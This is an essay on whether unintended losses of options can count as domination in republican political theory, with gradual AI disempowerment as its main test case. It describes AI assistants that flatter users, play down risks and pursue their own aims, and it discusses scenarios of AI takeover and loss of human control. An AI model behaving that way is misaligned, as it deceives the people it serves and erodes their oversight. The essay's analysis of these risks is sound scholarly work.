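# Unintended loss of options and the intent condition in theories of domination

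## What is domination, and where does intention enter its definition?

In political philosophy, domination is a relation in which one agent holds unchecked power over another. The idea comes from the Romans, who used *dominatio* for the relation that made a slave dependent on the will of a *dominus*, or master, and contrasted it with the *libertas* of the citizen. Since the 1990s, a number of philosophers and historians, led by Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, have rebuilt a political theory around that contrast. People call them republicans, or neo-republicans, after the Roman republic and the later writers who admired it. They define freedom as having no master, and they judge laws, workplaces and families by whether they leave anyone subject to one.

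Many republicans add that the power must be a power to interfere intentionally. This condition seems to matter little when the dominator is a slaveholder or a tyrant, but it matters a good deal when a loss of options builds up from many separate choices, none made in order to cause it. The most discussed recent example is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence replaces their participation step by step, with no coordinated seizure of power. Intention can enter the definition of domination in more than one place, and its position partly determines whether such a loss could be domination.

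### The master who never interferes

Republicans aim to correct a view they associate with Isaiah Berlin. In his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin described negative liberty, which people have to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The standard counterexample is a well-meaning slaveholder. The law allows him to whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he happens to leave them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a fair amount of freedom.

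The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two odd results of defining freedom as the absence of interference. A mild master's slaves must count as freer than a brutal master's, and a slave who learns to read his master's moods to avoid trouble must count as growing freer as he gets better at it. Republicans accept that the mild master's slaves have better lives and that the skill is worth having, but deny that either amounts to freedom, because the slaves still act only with the master's permission. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that a power that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last.

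In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit compares the republican view of freedom with those of Hobbes and Berlin by asking what kind of hindrance makes a choice unfree.

| | Source of the hindrance | Must it block the option completely? | Which options count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Any external constraint, natural obstacles included | Yes | Only the one the person prefers |
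| Berlin | A constraint that another agent imposes | No | Any |
| Republicans | Another agent's control, whether or not the agent uses it | No | Any |

Hobbes's focus on the preferred option implies that a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Berlin pressed this objection and concluded that every option in a free choice must be an open door, including the doors the person has no wish to push. Pettit agrees, but on his republican view a free choice also requires that no one else can shut the doors at their own discretion. If a bouncer has that power, then even when all the doors are open, whoever walks through does so because the bouncer lets them.

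The table also shows a kind of loss that republicans do not count as domination. A flood or an illness can remove an option, but neither is an agent who can decide whether the option stays available. Pettit still takes such losses seriously. He holds that a person who lacks the capacity to take an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice, so capacity is a precondition of freedom, and its loss is a different complaint from domination.

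Some defenders of the older view, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, doubt that there is a separate idea here. They suggest that people may just want security, a low chance of interference now and later, and that "non-domination" may be an obscure name for it. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him and never will. It seems strange to call his neighbours unfree. Republicans reply that interference can become less likely because a master is kinder or because he has less power, and that only reducing his power increases freedom. I doubt that this persuades anyone who shares Kramer's reaction to the giant, since it assumes that the slaveholder's case is the one to generalise from. The slaveholder example does show that someone can be unlikely to suffer interference while remaining in another's power, and that many people judge such a person unfree.

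Non-domination also doesn't cover everything that Berlin cared about. A community could regulate its members' lives in every detail under fixed, well-known rules that nobody can bend. Its members would have no master, but they would have hardly any choices. Most people would not want to live there, which suggests that having options has some value independent of who controls those options.

### From an option to a dominated person

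Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds the definition from smaller concepts, the most basic of which is the option. A choice consists of options, say X, Y and Z, which exclude one another, together cover all the possibilities, and are up to the person choosing. Differences that do not matter to the person do not make new options, so sending one's opinion to a newspaper by post or by email is normally the same option.

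Another agent interferes with the choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a bicycle. Wrecking it removes the owner's option of riding it, knifing the tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents it. Penalties count as replacement, because a fine turns "speak" into "speak and pay". An offer of money for speaking doesn't count if the person can refuse it, because it adds an option and leaves the original in place. This notion of interference is broad; Carter and Kramer, for instance, would count only removal.

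A power to interfere is dominating when its holder can use it at will, or more or less at will. Older texts call such power "arbitrary", which can wrongly suggest that it must be capricious or unjust. A master whose habits are perfectly predictable has as much of this power as any other, and the only test for arbitrary power is whether anything checks it. Pettit now prefers the term "uncontrolled".

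Republicans disagree about what sort of check on power is enough to prevent domination. For Pettit, the people subject to the power must control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob can frustrate her wishes tonight, but he does so on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. For Frank Lovett, another leading republican, public rules that reliably bind the powerful are enough, even if the people subject to the power had no part in writing them. He once accepted the consequence that a regime such as apartheid might cease to dominate, while remaining oppressive, if it kept strictly to explicit rules. That consequence is hard to accept, which explains much of the appeal of Pettit's version. But Pettit has to explain in what sense one citizen among millions controls a state.

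Taken together, these parts mean that an agent dominates a person in a choice to the extent that the agent has an uncontrolled power to interfere in it, whether or not the agent ever does. Domination comes in degrees because this power varies. A mugger has it for a few minutes in an alley, while a husband under a law that favours husbands has it for the length of the marriage. The power also varies in whether the agent can remove an option outright or only attach a penalty to it, and in whether the agent runs no risk in interfering or a little.

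Some dominated choices matter more than others. Having no say over where one lives is more serious than having no say over where one sits in a café. Republicans therefore use the basic liberties to explain when a person, and not just a choice, is dominated. These are the choices that people need in order to function well in their society. Pettit's examples include speech, association, religion, movement, changing one's job, and owning and trading under accepted rules. The list varies by society, so ancient Rome's would differ from a modern city's. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, which rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. They must also remain worth having when everyone exercises them. This rules out a liberty to address an audience whenever one pleases, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone else were talking too. Rules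 of the road and rules of debate turn these into liberties that everyone can have.

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how well the basic liberties must be protected. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that another's power to interfere might inspire. Because the test asks for good reason, a timid person with adequate protection passes despite feeling afraid, while a slave fails even if he is defiant. Someone can also fail without knowing it, and learn only years later that another person could have ruined them at any time. The test does not require complete immunity. Trivial penalties may not matter, and the prospect of public disgrace sometimes restrains the rich as well as a statute would. The test also allows some people to be richer than others, provided they can all still look one another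 in the eye in this way.

### What could be intentional

"Intentional domination" might mean that the dominator wants to dominate, that the act of interference would be deliberate, or that someone aims at the loss of options the act causes. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the standard accounts treat them differently.

No standard republican account requires the dominator to want to dominate. An employer whom the law allows to dismiss staff at will dominates them even if she would never dismiss anyone for their politics, because they can speak their minds at election time only while her goodwill lasts. She may even dislike having the power; Pettit expressly includes powers that their holders "wish they didn't possess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a man who rejects patriarchy and works to undermine it. He may still hold unjust power over women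 because of what his position, which he did not choose, enables him to do. Good character makes interference less likely but does not remove the power. Pettit has even held that nothing in the holder's own mind reduces domination, short of something disabling such as a deep-seated neurosis.

Our employer has not interfered, so we can only ask whether she would be doing so intentionally if she did. The phrase "at will" suggests that she would, since a power that one can use at will is a power to do something by deciding to do it. Republicans who require intention apply the requirement to the kind of act that the power enables.

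The loss of an option may itself be intended or unintended. Suppose the employer dismisses a man for criticising the government. She intends both to dismiss him and to take away his option of criticising the government while keeping his job. Suppose instead that she moves the whole firm to another town because the rent is lower. She moves on purpose, and one of her staff can no longer work within walking distance of his mother's house, but she did not intend to take that option away. If an accidental fire closes the building, she has done nothing on purpose. The man may be out of work in all three cases.

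People seldom make credible threats by accident, and deception is deliberate by its nature, although an honest mistake can mislead just as badly. But people can remove or replace someone's options without meaning to. A driver may crush a bicycle out of spite or because she never saw it, and either way the owner can no longer cycle home. A requirement of intention therefore mainly affects which removals and replacements count as interference. The phrase "intentional interference" leaves unclear whether the person interfering must intend only the act or also the loss. This distinction is easy to overlook when one person faces another, but much harder to overlook when many people make ordinary decisions that together close off an option, because each has acted on purpose without aiming at the loss.

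### Intent, agency and knowledge

Under the intent condition, only intentional or nearly intentional acts count as interference. Two other requirements often accompany it, but they concern the dominator rather than the act.

The agency condition requires that whatever dominates be an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett takes an agent to have a general ability to act intentionally on the basis of beliefs and desires. Individual people have that ability, and so, on most republican accounts, do groups organised enough to form and pursue aims, such as firms and states. The word "intentionally" appears in this condition too, which is a likely source of confusion. A firm satisfies the agency condition because it can act intentionally, even when it does something by accident.

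Under the knowledge condition, a dominator must be aware of having the power to interfere. Pettit defends the condition by distinguishing the power to interfere from the material means of interfering. Someone who does not know that they have the means is, strictly speaking, unable to use them. Suppose a landlord inherits a house and never reads the lease, which allows him to evict the tenant at a week's notice. By Pettit's reasoning, he does not dominate the tenant until he finds that clause. The condition applies only to the dominator, so the tenant need not know about the clause, either before or after the landlord finds it. The condition also differs from a requirement that people interfere knowingly, which concerns the act of interfering rather than the power to do so. Pettit notes that Philippe Van Parijs rejects that requirement, and one could agree with Van Parijs while still holding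 that dominators must know what powers they have.

A theory can drop any one of the three conditions and keep the other two. Without the knowledge condition, the landlord dominates his tenant from the day he inherits, although he is still an agent and evicting the tenant would still be a deliberate act. A theory that drops only the intent condition could count the employer's move to the cheaper town as interference with the man who wanted to work near his mother, provided the employer knew she had the power to move.

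Dropping the agency condition is more complicated. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, for example, hold that social norms and institutions can themselves dominate. A theorist who takes this view can still require intention and awareness, but since norms have neither, has to look for them in the people who act on the norms. A shopkeeper who turns a customer away because of her race does so deliberately and knows that he can, even if what dominates her is the whole system of segregation.

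## How can unrelated choices remove options that nobody meant to remove?

A hypothetical bus line has 1,000 regular riders and a standing rule that service stops when fewer than 600 people ride. A real bus company would make this decision itself, so the example uses a rule to avoid the question of whether the company interfered with its passengers.

Nine hundred of the riders could drive instead, and the other 100 could not, because of age, illness or the cost of a car. Anyone who switches to a car gains £3 a week, mostly in saved time. Once the bus has gone, everyone who can drive loses £5 a week, because the roads are busier and they have no other way to travel when the car breaks down. Each person who cannot drive loses £30 a week in taxi fares and in trips they no longer make.

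The drivers stop riding the bus one at a time. After 400 have stopped, 600 people still ride and the bus still runs. When the 401st driver stops, only 599 riders remain and the service ends. The other 499 drivers then switch to their cars too.

| | People | Weekly gain from driving, each | Weekly loss without the bus, each | Weekly total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can drive | 900 | £3 | £5 | −£1,800 |
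| Cannot drive | 100 | £0 | £30 | −£3,000 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | | | −£4,800 |

Only one of the 900 switches changes whether the bus runs. The first 400 leave the town £1,200 a week better off. The 401st ends the service and turns that gain into a loss of £4,800 a week, a difference of £6,000. The last 499 come after the service has ended. It would be strange to blame the 401st driver for the whole difference, because she did the same thing as the 400th, and if she had stayed on the bus, the next person to leave would have ended the service instead.

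Suppose a driver thinks only of her own costs, and let *p* be the probability that her departure ends a bus service that would otherwise have continued. By leaving, she expects to gain £3 and lose £5 × *p*, so leaving pays as long as *p* is below 60 per cent. *p* is close to zero while 900 people still ride, and also if she is sure that other people will end the service anyway. She may see the end of the bus coming, regret it, and be right that she cannot prevent it by staying.

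A public count of riders would help a little. If everyone knew that exactly 600 people were riding, each of the 500 who could drive would know that leaving meant losing £5 to gain £3, and might stay. But the service would still end as soon as one rider moved away. Restoring it would be much harder, because once everyone who can drive has switched, 500 of them would have to return together.

The 100 people who cannot drive have lost the option of taking the bus, though nobody meant to take it from them. Their loss is like that of the man whose employer moved to another town to save rent, because in both cases people acted deliberately but did not intend the loss. The employer, however, could have prevented his loss by staying, whereas no single driver could have saved the bus for long.

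### The argument for gradual disempowerment

AI could reduce people's influence over their institutions in much the same way, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier accounts of an AI catastrophe describe systems that seize control suddenly, whereas here firms, governments and individuals hand over more and more tasks, each for ordinary reasons. The argument has six claims:

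1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two kinds of human influence keep them that way: explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the implicit influence that people have because institutions need their labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
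4. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can bring about a loss of influence over the rest.
6. Enough loss across all of them would leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and might eventually threaten their survival.

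People can have implicit influence without deciding to exert it. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated even if they never vote, and a government that relies on human soldiers cannot easily order them to fire on their own families. Because institutions have always needed people, it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour comes from votes and laws and how much from this need. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, attributes most of it to the need. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he argued that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

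Competition also explains why people would hand over tasks that give them influence. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* asks readers to imagine running Hammer Co. when a technology company releases robots that make hammers far faster and AI agents that can run the business side. An owner who likes her staff may want to keep them, but if a rival buys the robots and cuts its prices, she has to follow or lose her customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms replacing human managers with AI because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage, then needing still more AI to keep pace with operations that AI already runs. People would lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

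Kulveit and colleagues identify other pressures. A firm can copy a capable AI system in a moment, whereas a person takes decades to raise and train. People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which would increase the machines' advantage.

These pressures are stronger than the one on the bus riders. Someone who could drive but stays on the bus gives up £3 a week, and can keep doing so as long as the bus runs. A firm that refuses to adopt AI may go out of business, and then its refusal no longer has any effect. The process therefore requires only that those who adopt AI displace those who do not, even if some people never want or accept it.

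The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, although they may be richer. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people would live well, but their share of all spending would be a fiftieth of what it is now. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. The relative kind is harder to notice because it may involve no hardship. Neither kind has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The bus riders are close to this position once all 900 drivers have switched, because they would have to organise 500 people to get the service back.

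The fifth claim is meant to explain why the state might not protect people from a loss of economic influence. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose voters demand a law to protect jobs. Firms that have already replaced their workers can afford to lobby against it, and a government that collects most of its revenue from those firms has a reason to listen. Meanwhile, people who get news, entertainment and some of their company from AI systems may come to see the handover as normal and stop asking for protection.

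In *Memetic Capture* (2026), this spiral begins with culture, because culture forms the values that people use to govern the economy and the state. The paper presents social media as proof that AI can already radicalise politics, shift elections and erode trust in institutions. The work it cites for this, Gillespie (2014), predates most of the events that such a claim would have to cover. It is reasonable to conjecture that culture comes first, but the spiral could as easily start in the labour market.

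### What evidence there is

Historical evidence gives some support to the first two claims. Governments have often widened rights when they needed taxpayers, workers or soldiers, and that need plausibly contributed. The later claims are inferences, because no society has ever run without human labour and nobody has data on how the institutions of such a society would treat people.

The closest comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens once AI capital provides the revenue. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public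 jobs, subsidies and services. Those two countries do illustrate relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens are comfortable but have little say in how they are governed. Norway's government remains responsive to voters despite its large oil income, but Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work. The comparison makes it plausible that dependence on citizens helps keep governments responsive, but it gives little idea of how fast an established democracy would decay without that dependence.

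*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller effect, situational disempowerment, in people's everyday use of AI assistants. This occurs when an interaction leads a user to misperceive reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations, according to *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, an essay about the research. These data concern individuals, and a person can take bad advice from an assistant without any institution becoming less responsive to people.

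Gradual disempowerment could begin before AI systems replace workers entirely, because people who work with AI will probably compete with people who work without it. For example, one newspaper's journalists might write their own editorials while another's approve drafts from an assistant. If the assistant's drafts subtly misstate what the journalists value, and the second paper wins because it is cheaper, the public reads more editorials that express nobody's values, even though a person signed each one. Whether this process has begun would depend on which firms win and what they produce, which researchers cannot learn from conversation records.

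In RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon distinguish three ways in which people could lose control of a decision. For example, an employer with a five-person hiring committee could automate some members' work and remove them from the committee (disenfranchisement), give an AI system a vote (AI enfranchisement), or keep all five people and let software draw up the shortlist (agenda control). Under agenda control, the members still make the final choice, but they never hear of the candidates the software left out, so they cannot object to losing them.

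In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A coalition is decisive when its members can settle a matter regardless of what everyone else prefers, and minimal when it would lose that power if any member left. It could be a handful of people or a group of AI systems. The model makes the idea of eroding agency more precise and helps identify what to measure, but it is not evidence that the erosion is happening or that it would reach the end state.

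### Would people notice and stop it?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that unrelated choices about AI would gradually disempower people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI (AI that does not faithfully serve people's interests) or leave a small group in charge.

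Davidson starts with who would own the machines. People might stop earning wages, but if AI systems earn none either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so most people would still lose influence to those few. In culture, AI systems might produce nearly everything, but people with money would still decide what to buy. In the state, Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would let themselves be pushed aside, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that it is about ten times less likely for everyone to be disempowered despite solved alignment than for either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI to occur.

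Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership may protect people less than Davidson supposes. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives only on capital depends entirely on the state to enforce property rights. They also doubt that buyers would control culture, because culture shapes what people want to buy. People may also keep formal power long after they have lost actual power. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say over them.

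The last example also counts against the defenders. Charles I was executed after losing a war with Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those who refused. Formal power did become separate from real power, but this happened through open conflict that everyone noticed.

Besides noticing, people would need to be able to act together. Davidson compares the situation of the states and companies leading in AI to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. When the game repeats, each can punish the other for racing, so restraint can become stable. Davidson thinks this is feasible because there are so few leaders and because AI could help them negotiate.

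The main difficulty may be agreeing on who gives up what. On the bus line, the town does best if exactly 400 people drive, but all 900 who can drive have a reason to want to be among them. They could agree that the bus must survive and still disagree about which 500 of them should stay on it. States and firms that want to limit competition in AI face a similar problem, with more money at stake and less reliable information about who is keeping to the deal. Duvenaud also argues that faithful AI assistants would not remove the problem. If each person's assistant serves that person perfectly, it may help them compete harder.

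Davidson tried to construct the best story in which nobody stays in charge, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty companies develop the leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for particular customers. Firms compete by selling assistants that flatter their users and play down the risks. The assistants do not seek power, but they spend some resources on their own aims, and people come to think this is fine. Those who object use less AI, start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. The story depends on AI staying moderately misaligned for a long time, which Davidson doubts. He thinks the systems would either be good enough to help people finish aligning them, or bad enough to raise the older worry about AI that seeks power.

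Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less hopeful. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as a major danger even if the world survives more sudden ones, and he knows of no good proposed solution.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a sociological objection: the story of disempowerment includes the feedback that makes matters worse but omits the kind that would slow them down, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws. Jedlička doubts that societies would slide into disempowerment without attempts at significant revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers recently went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the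 textile workers were. Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary by region, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

He is right that people resist rather than merely watch. But the machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of their revolts was often short-lived. Workers in those years also still had influence because employers needed them, which is why strikes work. If AI removes that need, future protesters may achieve less than past ones did. Regional differences are a better reason for doubt. One cautious region might lose ground to its competitors, as a single cautious firm would, but a large economy that regulates its own market can hold out longer than Hammer Co.

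People might also notice the problem and still put off dealing with it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that rush to help when a sector visibly collapses but ignore the slow decline of people's role in the economy. The paper offers a scenario set around 2049, not data, but the pattern is familiar from pensions and climate policy. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment at which people lose their agency. Handing over decisions might even feel like a relief. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a system handles. Like a public count of bus riders, these figures would let people see that they were approaching a threshold, but only if someone knew where the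 threshold was.

It seems more likely that most people would lose influence while a few kept it than that everyone would lose it. Davidson accepts that markets and competition could produce this unequal outcome without anyone trying to grab power. That makes it a hard case for theories of domination, even if the forecast that everyone would lose influence is wrong.

### What a theory of domination has to classify

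*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that effects need not be proportional to their causes. "Unintentional" describes the process as a whole, but the decisions within it are mostly deliberate, as the bus riders' were. The two cases share five features that bear on whether such a loss could be domination.

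| Feature | Bus line | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Each driver wants a quicker journey | Each firm, office or user wants to save money, time or effort |
| No decisive contributor | One switch in 900 ends the service, and any driver might have made it | Most adopters change almost nothing alone, though a few large firms and states might |
| Partial foresight | Drivers may see ridership falling without knowing whether their own departure matters | Researchers have published warnings, but few adopters can tell what their own choice adds |
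| Unequal losses | A driver loses £2 a week overall, and a non-driver £30 | Owners of capital may keep influence that people who live on wages lose |
| Losers who are also contributors | 401 of the 1,000 losers helped to end the service by leaving before it stopped | Many of those who lose influence also use AI or buy from firms that do |

The AI case fits the second row less well than the bus case. If Davidson is right that a few dozen people run the states and companies that matter most, some contributors could slow the process considerably, which makes them more like the employer who moved her firm than like a bus rider. A theory might then treat a government that replaces its civil service differently from a shopkeeper who buys accounting software.

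People can also come to foresee the loss while the process is under way. The first drivers to leave the bus could hardly have guessed what would follow, but someone who leaves knowing that 610 people are riding is better able to foresee it. Warnings about gradual disempowerment have been public since early 2025. A firm that reads them and goes ahead still does not intend the loss, but it can no longer claim that nobody foresaw it.

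Only some of the people who lost the bus helped to end it. The 401 drivers who left while it was still running contributed to their own loss of £2 a week, and it would be odd for any of them to complain of having a master. The other 499 drivers and the 100 people who cannot drive rode the bus until it stopped and did nothing to bring about its end. Each person who cannot drive also lost fifteen times as much as each driver.

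## Why do republican theorists require intentional interference?

Pettit set out the intent condition in *Republicanism* (1997), where he says that getting in someone's way by accident, or competing with them for scarce goods, does not count as interference. The bus riders' loss resembles both cases, since none of the drivers meant to end the service and each was only looking for a better way to travel. Pettit has returned to the subject several times since, changing his wording more than his view of such cases.

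### Pettit's wording from 1997 to 2026

In his 1997 book, Pettit says that someone who interferes makes another person's choice worse in a way that is "more or less intentional". He includes any conduct that could sensibly attract a charge of negligence. A driver who crushes a bicycle out of spite interferes with its owner, and so may a driver who crushes it because she did not bother to look, but a driver whose brakes fail without warning does not. Pettit sets this condition because he thinks a theory of freedom would otherwise cover too much. Protecting people from what others may try to do to them is a different task from protecting them from chance, incapacity and scarcity, and he thought it essential for political philosophy to distinguish the two.

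In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit compares a system of property with the natural environment, to the extent that the system is the unplanned result of people trading and adjusting to one another over a long time. A mountain range can limit where people farm without dominating them. By the same reasoning, an unplanned system of property can leave people with fewer options, or options that are harder to pursue, without dominating them. Pettit allows that they may still have grounds for complaint. His comparison covers only the overall pattern of property, so he also allows that some people in a market can dominate others, such as an employer whose workers cannot afford to leave.

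In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit divides the hindrances to a choice into those that "invade" it, by imposing someone else's will on it, and those that "vitiate" it, by only taking away something the person needs in order to choose, such as health or money. A bus driver who refuses to let a man board because of the man's politics invades his choice, while a broken leg that keeps him from boarding vitiates it, though he may be equally stuck at the stop in both cases. The end of the bus service also vitiates choice, because the 100 people who cannot drive have fewer ways to travel, but nobody has taken control of where they go. This division also makes intention less of a separate requirement than it was in 1997, since a person can hardly impose their will on someone else without intending to do something.

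In his draft of September 2026, Pettit defines interference without mentioning intention, but most of his examples are things people do on purpose, such as using force, setting an agenda, deceiving and manipulating. His disagreement with Van Parijs, who thinks interference "need not be conducted knowingly", also implies that Pettit thinks it must be.

Knowing that one will cause a loss is a weaker condition than intending to cause it, so a knowledge requirement should count some acts as interference that an intention requirement excludes. But it should still exclude negligence, because a careless driver does not know what she is about to crush.

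| Act | 1997 wording | 2026 wording, if knowledge is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A driver crushes a bicycle out of spite | Interference | Interference |
| A driver crushes a bicycle because she did not look | Interference, as negligence | Not interference |
| An employer moves her firm to save rent, knowing that one of her staff will no longer be able to work near his mother | Doubtful, since she is not trying to make his choice worse | Interference |
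| A buyer outbids a rival for the last house in a village | Not interference, as competition | Interference |
| A driver leaves the bus while 900 people still ride it | Not interference | Not interference |

The house buyer shows why Pettit probably does not mean that knowledge alone is enough for interference. She knows that her rival will not get the house. If that made her an interferer, much ordinary trade would also count as interference, which Pettit excluded in 1997 and gives no sign of wanting to include now. In the same draft he still counts acting "with negligent indifference" among the things a dominating agent may be able to do. He also treats losses that occur in a "non-intentional manner" separately from the laws that protect people from one another. The new wording reads like a shorter statement of the old view, in a paper mainly about something else, even though it looks looser.

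Pettit has become more explicit about the knowledge condition. In 1997 he required that a power to interfere be ready for use, unlike the musical capacity of a gifted person who has never picked up an instrument. By 2026 he also required that the holder know about the power. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who believes that what republicans object to is better called inferiority to other people, replies that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that people tend to find out what they can do. Pettit considers the point about constraints irrelevant. He grants that people tend to discover their powers, but thinks this shows only that domination is likely to begin, not that it has begun.

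This condition has an odd result in the bus case. Suppose exactly 600 people are riding, so that any of them could end the service by leaving. A passenger who does not know the count does not know she could do this, and so has no power in Pettit's sense. If the company publishes the count, all 600 gain the power at once. A passenger who could drive instead, and who disliked the others, could then take the bus away from them at a cost to herself of £2 a week. It would be strange to call her their master, since each of them can do the same to her, and she loses the power as soon as one more passenger joins.

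Still, the example helps to show how much the intent condition excludes. People who know they can cause a loss as a side effect can usually cause it on purpose too. The employer who moved her firm to save rent could also have moved it to get rid of one man, so if nothing checks her, he is in her power whatever her reasons for moving. The condition therefore makes little difference to who dominates whom when one agent knowingly controls the outcome. It matters much more when 900 people are riding and no driver could end the service even if she wanted to.

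### Lovett and Hayek

Lovett reaches the same conclusion about the bus line for a different reason. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), he holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. He measures dependence by how much they would lose by leaving. The people who cannot drive do depend on the bus, since losing it costs each of them £30 a week, but no one in that relationship has power over them. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". Because he starts from relationships between agents rather than from interference, he has less need for a special rule about accidents.

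The liberal economist Friedrich Hayek had defended a similar limit decades earlier. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he described freedom as independence from another person's arbitrary will, which sounds republican. But for Hayek the threat to this independence was coercion, in which one person controls another's circumstances to make them serve the coercer's ends. On this view, someone who takes a miserable job to avoid hunger is not coerced, even if only one employer will hire him. Hayek thought that such a predicament affects a person's freedom no differently from a fire or a flood, as long as nobody created it to make that person serve them.

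Mantzavinos (2021), in *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, imagines Pettit at lunch with a student who takes Hayek's side. The student quotes Hayek's remark that "we may be free and yet miserable", and adds that a poor peasant may be free while a courtier living in luxury is still a servant. The student wants to keep liberty distinct from wealth, because otherwise any redistribution of wealth could pass as an increase in liberty. The fictional Pettit agrees that freedom is not the only good, but answers that people who lack the resources to function in their society are likely to live in fear of the rich and watch what they say and whom they meet.

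Hayek and Pettit would agree about the bus line but disagree about the only employer in town. On Pettit's view, the employer dominates a man who has nowhere else to work if she can dismiss him at will, whatever the reason he has no alternative. Hayek came closer to this position when he imagined people who settle around an oasis, expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. A second spring then dries up, and the owner of the remaining one can make them do whatever he demands. Hayek called the owner's use of his spring coercion, although nobody had planned the drought.

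### Being at someone's mercy

Republicans most often defend the intent condition by arguing that domination consists in subjection to a will. Pettit calls this the "evil of subjection to another's will", a phrase that *Critical notice of On the people's terms* (2020) takes up. Kant similarly wrote, in a passage that Mantzavinos quotes, that human beings depend on many external things, but that being under another's will is "harder and more unnatural than this yoke of necessity".

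Pettit gives a reason for treating this kind of dependence as special. Suppose a flood and a quarrelsome neighbour are equally unlikely to wreck someone's garden. The gardener has reason to worry about each in proportion to the odds. But if the neighbour could wreck it with impunity, the gardener also has reason to object, because the garden survives only while the neighbour permits it. That reason does not weaken as the neighbour becomes less likely to act.

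Having to please someone is part of what makes domination degrading. A slave can flatter his master, and an employee can keep quiet about politics to protect her job. The bus passengers who cannot drive have no one to please, so they lack this further reason to object. They could flatter all 900 drivers and would gain nothing unless hundreds of them responded.

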